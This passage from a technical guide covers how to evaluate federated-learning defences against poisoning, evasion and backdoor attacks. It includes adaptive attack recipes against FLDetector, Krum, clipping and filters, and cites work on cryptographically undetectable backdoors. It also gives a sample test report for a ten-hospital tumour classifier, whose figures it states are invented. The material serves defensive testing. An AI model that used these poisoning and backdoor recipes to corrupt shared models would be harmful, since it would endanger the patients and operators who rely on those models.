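| Limited settings | Only 24% tested a cross-device federation | Test at large scale, and weigh the defence's benefit against its cost |
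| Naive attacks | About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | Use strong published attacks and adaptive ones |
| Unfair metrics | Only 4% reported results for each client | Report accuracy for each client and each class |

They then retested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. FedRecover rebuilds a model after an attack, estimating most of the honest clients' updates from stored records instead of asking for them again. In most of the retests, 20% of clients were malicious and pushed the model in the opposite direction to the honest clients' average update.

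Results depended heavily on the dataset. With the trimmed mean and FedAvg, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points or less on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. FedRecover raised MNIST accuracy from 80% to 91%, just below the original 92%, but remained 11 points below the original on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. When the researchers slightly altered the images or labels, FLDetector still found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST.

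Skewed data did little harm without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering the Dirichlet alpha from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 88% to 86%. Under attack, the same change reduced it from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%. Another common way to split data is to put clients into groups that each favour one class. With the most skewed version of this split, accuracy was still 75% under the first attack, probably because clients within a group have such similar data. Khan and colleagues found that Dirichlet splits are more like real federated data.

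The training algorithm matters because a slow one gives the attacker more rounds. An attack on a model trained on MNIST lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% over 50 rounds of FedAvg. An operator should run its tests with the algorithm it plans to use.

To test at scale, the researchers trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 Stack Overflow users. Plain averaging performed much worse when 20% of clients were malicious, but the attack had no effect when the share was small (below 5% in one passage, below 2% in another). FLDetector and FedRecover don't suit such a federation because they need a history of updates from each client. FedRecover also needed about 200 GB to store the updates from one MNIST run. In another comparison, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with honest clients reached about 80% with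 the same amount of communication. Baselines should therefore include the simplest alternative to a defence, such as retraining, as well as no defence.

The adaptive attack on FLDetector is a good template for other tests. Each malicious client calculates the update that FLDetector predicts for it, then adds a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. With FedAvg and 20% malicious clients, FLDetector missed all of them on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed two thirds of them and removed 17% of the honest clients. (According to the paper, some malicious clients escaped in all but one of its tests, but its table shows two exceptions out of 32.) Such mistakes also affect FedRecover, which relies on a detector. When the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and removed 30% of honest ones, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% before the attack.

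Overall accuracy hid much of the damage. On FEMNIST, the attack on the trimmed mean lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most individual clients was below 66%. On a version of CIFAR-10 with ten times as many examples of one class, overall accuracy under attack was 48%, but the average accuracy across classes was 27%.

Three defences can't represent all 50, but these results are reason enough to distrust a defence that has passed only easy tests. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that several attacks became unstable, lost their effect or visibly damaged ordinary accuracy under more realistic conditions. Their tests had 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server chose ten at random in each round. To be 99% sure of having at least four malicious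 clients in a round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100. This is a persuasive reason to think that tests exaggerate the danger for phones, but it doesn't apply to ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

### Evasion: AutoAttack and hidden gradients

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four evasion attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because researchers often tested their own defences with badly chosen settings. Its four attacks are:

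- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and returns to the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different measure of error, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

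An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

The second measure of error is there because a very confident model can have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. If $z_y$ is the model's score for the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

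If the scores are 9, 6 and 3 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the model look far more confident but leaves the DLR at −0.5, so the attack still works.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that involved no randomness. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which ran it on 1,024 images per model. A sample that size gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

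A tumour classifier with only two classes, "tumour" and "clear", needs a modified version of AutoAttack. The DLR formula requires at least three classes, and the form AutoAttack uses, which aims for a particular wrong class, requires four. The tester can instead run Auto-PGD on the plain difference between the two scores and keep the other three attacks.

Gradient masking, which can inflate a CLEVER score, can also make a model pass a weak attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

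- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does more damage than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the model where gradient-based attacks fail.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests shows the second sign. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Its accuracy was between 32% and 79% under the three attacks that use gradients, but 20.4% under Square Attack and 18.5% under all four attacks combined.

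A model with none of these signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. It is better to attack the suspected cause directly. If a filter in front of the network blocks the gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the filter as normal but calculate the gradients as if it left the image unchanged. If the defence adds random noise, they average the gradients over many random draws. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, so it should come before an adaptive attack of this kind, not replace it.

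### Poisoning: finding the point of failure

The right adaptive attack depends on how the defence works. Fenaux and colleagues give a recipe for each main type:

- Against clipping, the malicious client scales its update to exactly the permitted length.
- Against Krum, it sends a mixture of its harmful update and the honest average. It simulates Krum and halves the search range up to ten times to find the most harmful mixture that Krum still selects.
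- Against a filter that scores updates, it adds the score to its own training objective, so that it learns to do harm while looking normal.
- Against fine-tuning, it enlarges its updates until removing the backdoor would also damage the model.

Two attacks in the research framework *ByzFL* automatically try a range of strengths in each round and use the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. Attackers may also use different methods at the same time. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested this with 25 clients, of whom 6 or 12 were malicious and used six attacks between them. Every aggregation rule tested did worse when more clients were malicious and when the data was more skewed.

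A tester should therefore vary both the number of malicious clients and the degree of skew until the defence fails. *ByzFL* runs every chosen attack on a grid of these conditions and reports the accuracy under the most damaging attack for each combination. It uses the best accuracy the model reached at any time during training, which can overstate the accuracy of the final model. Hospitals should instead measure the model they would deploy, after any final fine-tuning.

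Hospitals can change the skew without moving any scans. To become more alike, each can leave out some scans so that half of the rest show tumours. To become less alike, each can leave out most of its rarer class. The number of scans should stay the same throughout, so that the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. The aggregation rule should also keep its normal settings, because the hospitals won't know during a real attack how many members are malicious.

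The following grid uses invented figures for the ten-hospital configuration. It gives accuracy under the worst attack, and a fall of more than 5 points from the top row counts as failure:

| Malicious hospitals | Equal tumour shares | Hospitals' own data | Rarer class mostly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 77% (fails) |
| 2 | 87% | 71% (fails) | 58% (fails) |
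| 3 | 79% (fails) | 55% (fails) | 51% (fails) |

Reporting only the 85% would make the defence look safe. The grid shows that a second malicious hospital would lower that figure by another 14 points, and that a single one could cause a similar drop if the hospitals' patients became less alike.

The number of attackers in a test matters for real defences too. Fenaux and colleagues needed four malicious clients out of 20 to break Multi-Metrics, and the backdoor then worked 98.9% of the time. A test that stopped at three would have missed this failure. FLAME broke with two malicious clients, when the backdoor worked 55.6% of the time, and this rose to 98.3% with eight.

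*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) follows much of this advice. It tests with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, at two levels of skew, and averages five runs. However, it divides the data by groups of similar clients, the method that made the trimmed mean look stronger in Khan and colleagues' retests.

In a small federation, it also matters which member is malicious. With ten hospitals, testing each one as the attacker takes ten runs per attack, and testing every pair takes 45. The report should give the worst result as well as the average, since a real intruder may choose the hospital most useful for the attack.

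### Backdoors: what a low success rate leaves open

A backdoor test plants a known trigger and measures how often it works. The rate can jump from round to round, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting its mean and spread over the last 10% of rounds, $L$:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}a_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t\in L}(a_t-\mu)^2}$$

where $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$. (They call $\sigma$ a variance, but the formula gives a standard deviation.) If the rate alternates between 10% and 90%, a test of the final round alone might report either figure. The mean of 50% and spread of 40 points show that the outcome depends on when training stops. Hospitals should also test the exact model they deploy, because one bad round is enough if it happens to be the last.

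A low rate shows that the defence stopped the triggers the tester tried, but the finished model may still have a backdoor, because a real attacker can choose a different trigger. Even a square of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, allows $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Testing more ordinary scans doesn't help much either. If a natural trigger appears in one scan out of 100,000, a test set of 1,000 scans has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

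Better detection software can't remove this problem entirely. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proved that no detector can work against every attacker without some knowledge of the attack, unless the set of possible inputs is very small. This result doesn't rule out detectors that work in specific situations.

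*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build backdoors that no efficient test can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the secret key, a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find even one input where it differs from the clean version. Some of these backdoors persist through further training. Evasion tests are limited in the same way, because a model could be practically indistinguishable from a robust one and still have an adversarial example for every input.

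However, the attacker in that work trains the whole model. One hospital among ten doesn't control the network's design or its random starting values, so these constructions don't apply directly. They are a more serious concern if the attacker runs the server, or if the hospitals start from a network that someone else trained.

### A sample test report

This report is for the ten-hospital configuration, and all its figures are invented. In the threat model, the attackers are one malicious hospital that knows the aggregation rule and an outsider who knows the model's parameters and alters scans. The test set has 100 scans from each hospital. The poisoning results are averages of ten runs, with a different malicious hospital in each.

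| Test | Pass mark | Undefended | Defended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, no attack | At least 85% | 92% | 88% | Pass |
| Accuracy at the worst-served hospital (the cancer centre) | At least 85% | 89% | 74% | **Fail** |
| Robust accuracy, adapted AutoAttack, budget 2/255 | At least 50% | 1% | 57% | Pass |
| Accuracy with one malicious hospital, worst attack | At least 83% | 50% | 85% | Pass |
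| Success of the white-square backdoor | At most 10% | 98% | 6% | Pass |
| Success of a backdoor on rare inputs | At most 10% | 97% | 64% | **Fail** |
| Malicious hospitals needed to break accuracy | At least 2 | 1 | 2 | Pass |

The hospitals should not deploy this model yet. The cancer centre's accuracy fell by 15 points, perhaps because the aggregation rule regularly drops the centre's updates. The hospitals could check this in the training records, then repeat the tests with clipping alone. The malicious hospital in the threat model could also still plant the backdoor on rare inputs.

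The robustness score from Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues would give a quite different picture of the same two models. Suppose that the defences raise the CLEVER metric from 0.20 to 0.45. Neither model uses personalisation, and ten clients earn nothing, so the average of the four metrics is

$$\frac{0.20+0.92+0+0}{4}=0.28\quad\text{(undefended)},\qquad \frac{0.45+0.88+0+0}{4}\approx 0.33\quad\text{(defended)}$$

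The score and the tests both show an improvement, but the score rises by only 0.05 while robust accuracy rises from 1% to 57%. The score barely reflects the two failed tests. The drop at the cancer centre lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points and the score by about 0.004, and the backdoor on rare inputs does not affect the score.

The test results apply only to the model and settings that the hospitals tested. After each retraining, they should repeat the evasion test, the accuracy check for each hospital and the known-trigger tests on the new model. Repeating these takes far less computation than training the model. They should repeat the full poisoning grid when a hospital joins or leaves, when the patient mix changes noticeably, or when anyone changes the aggregation rule, the clipping limit or the final fine-tuning.
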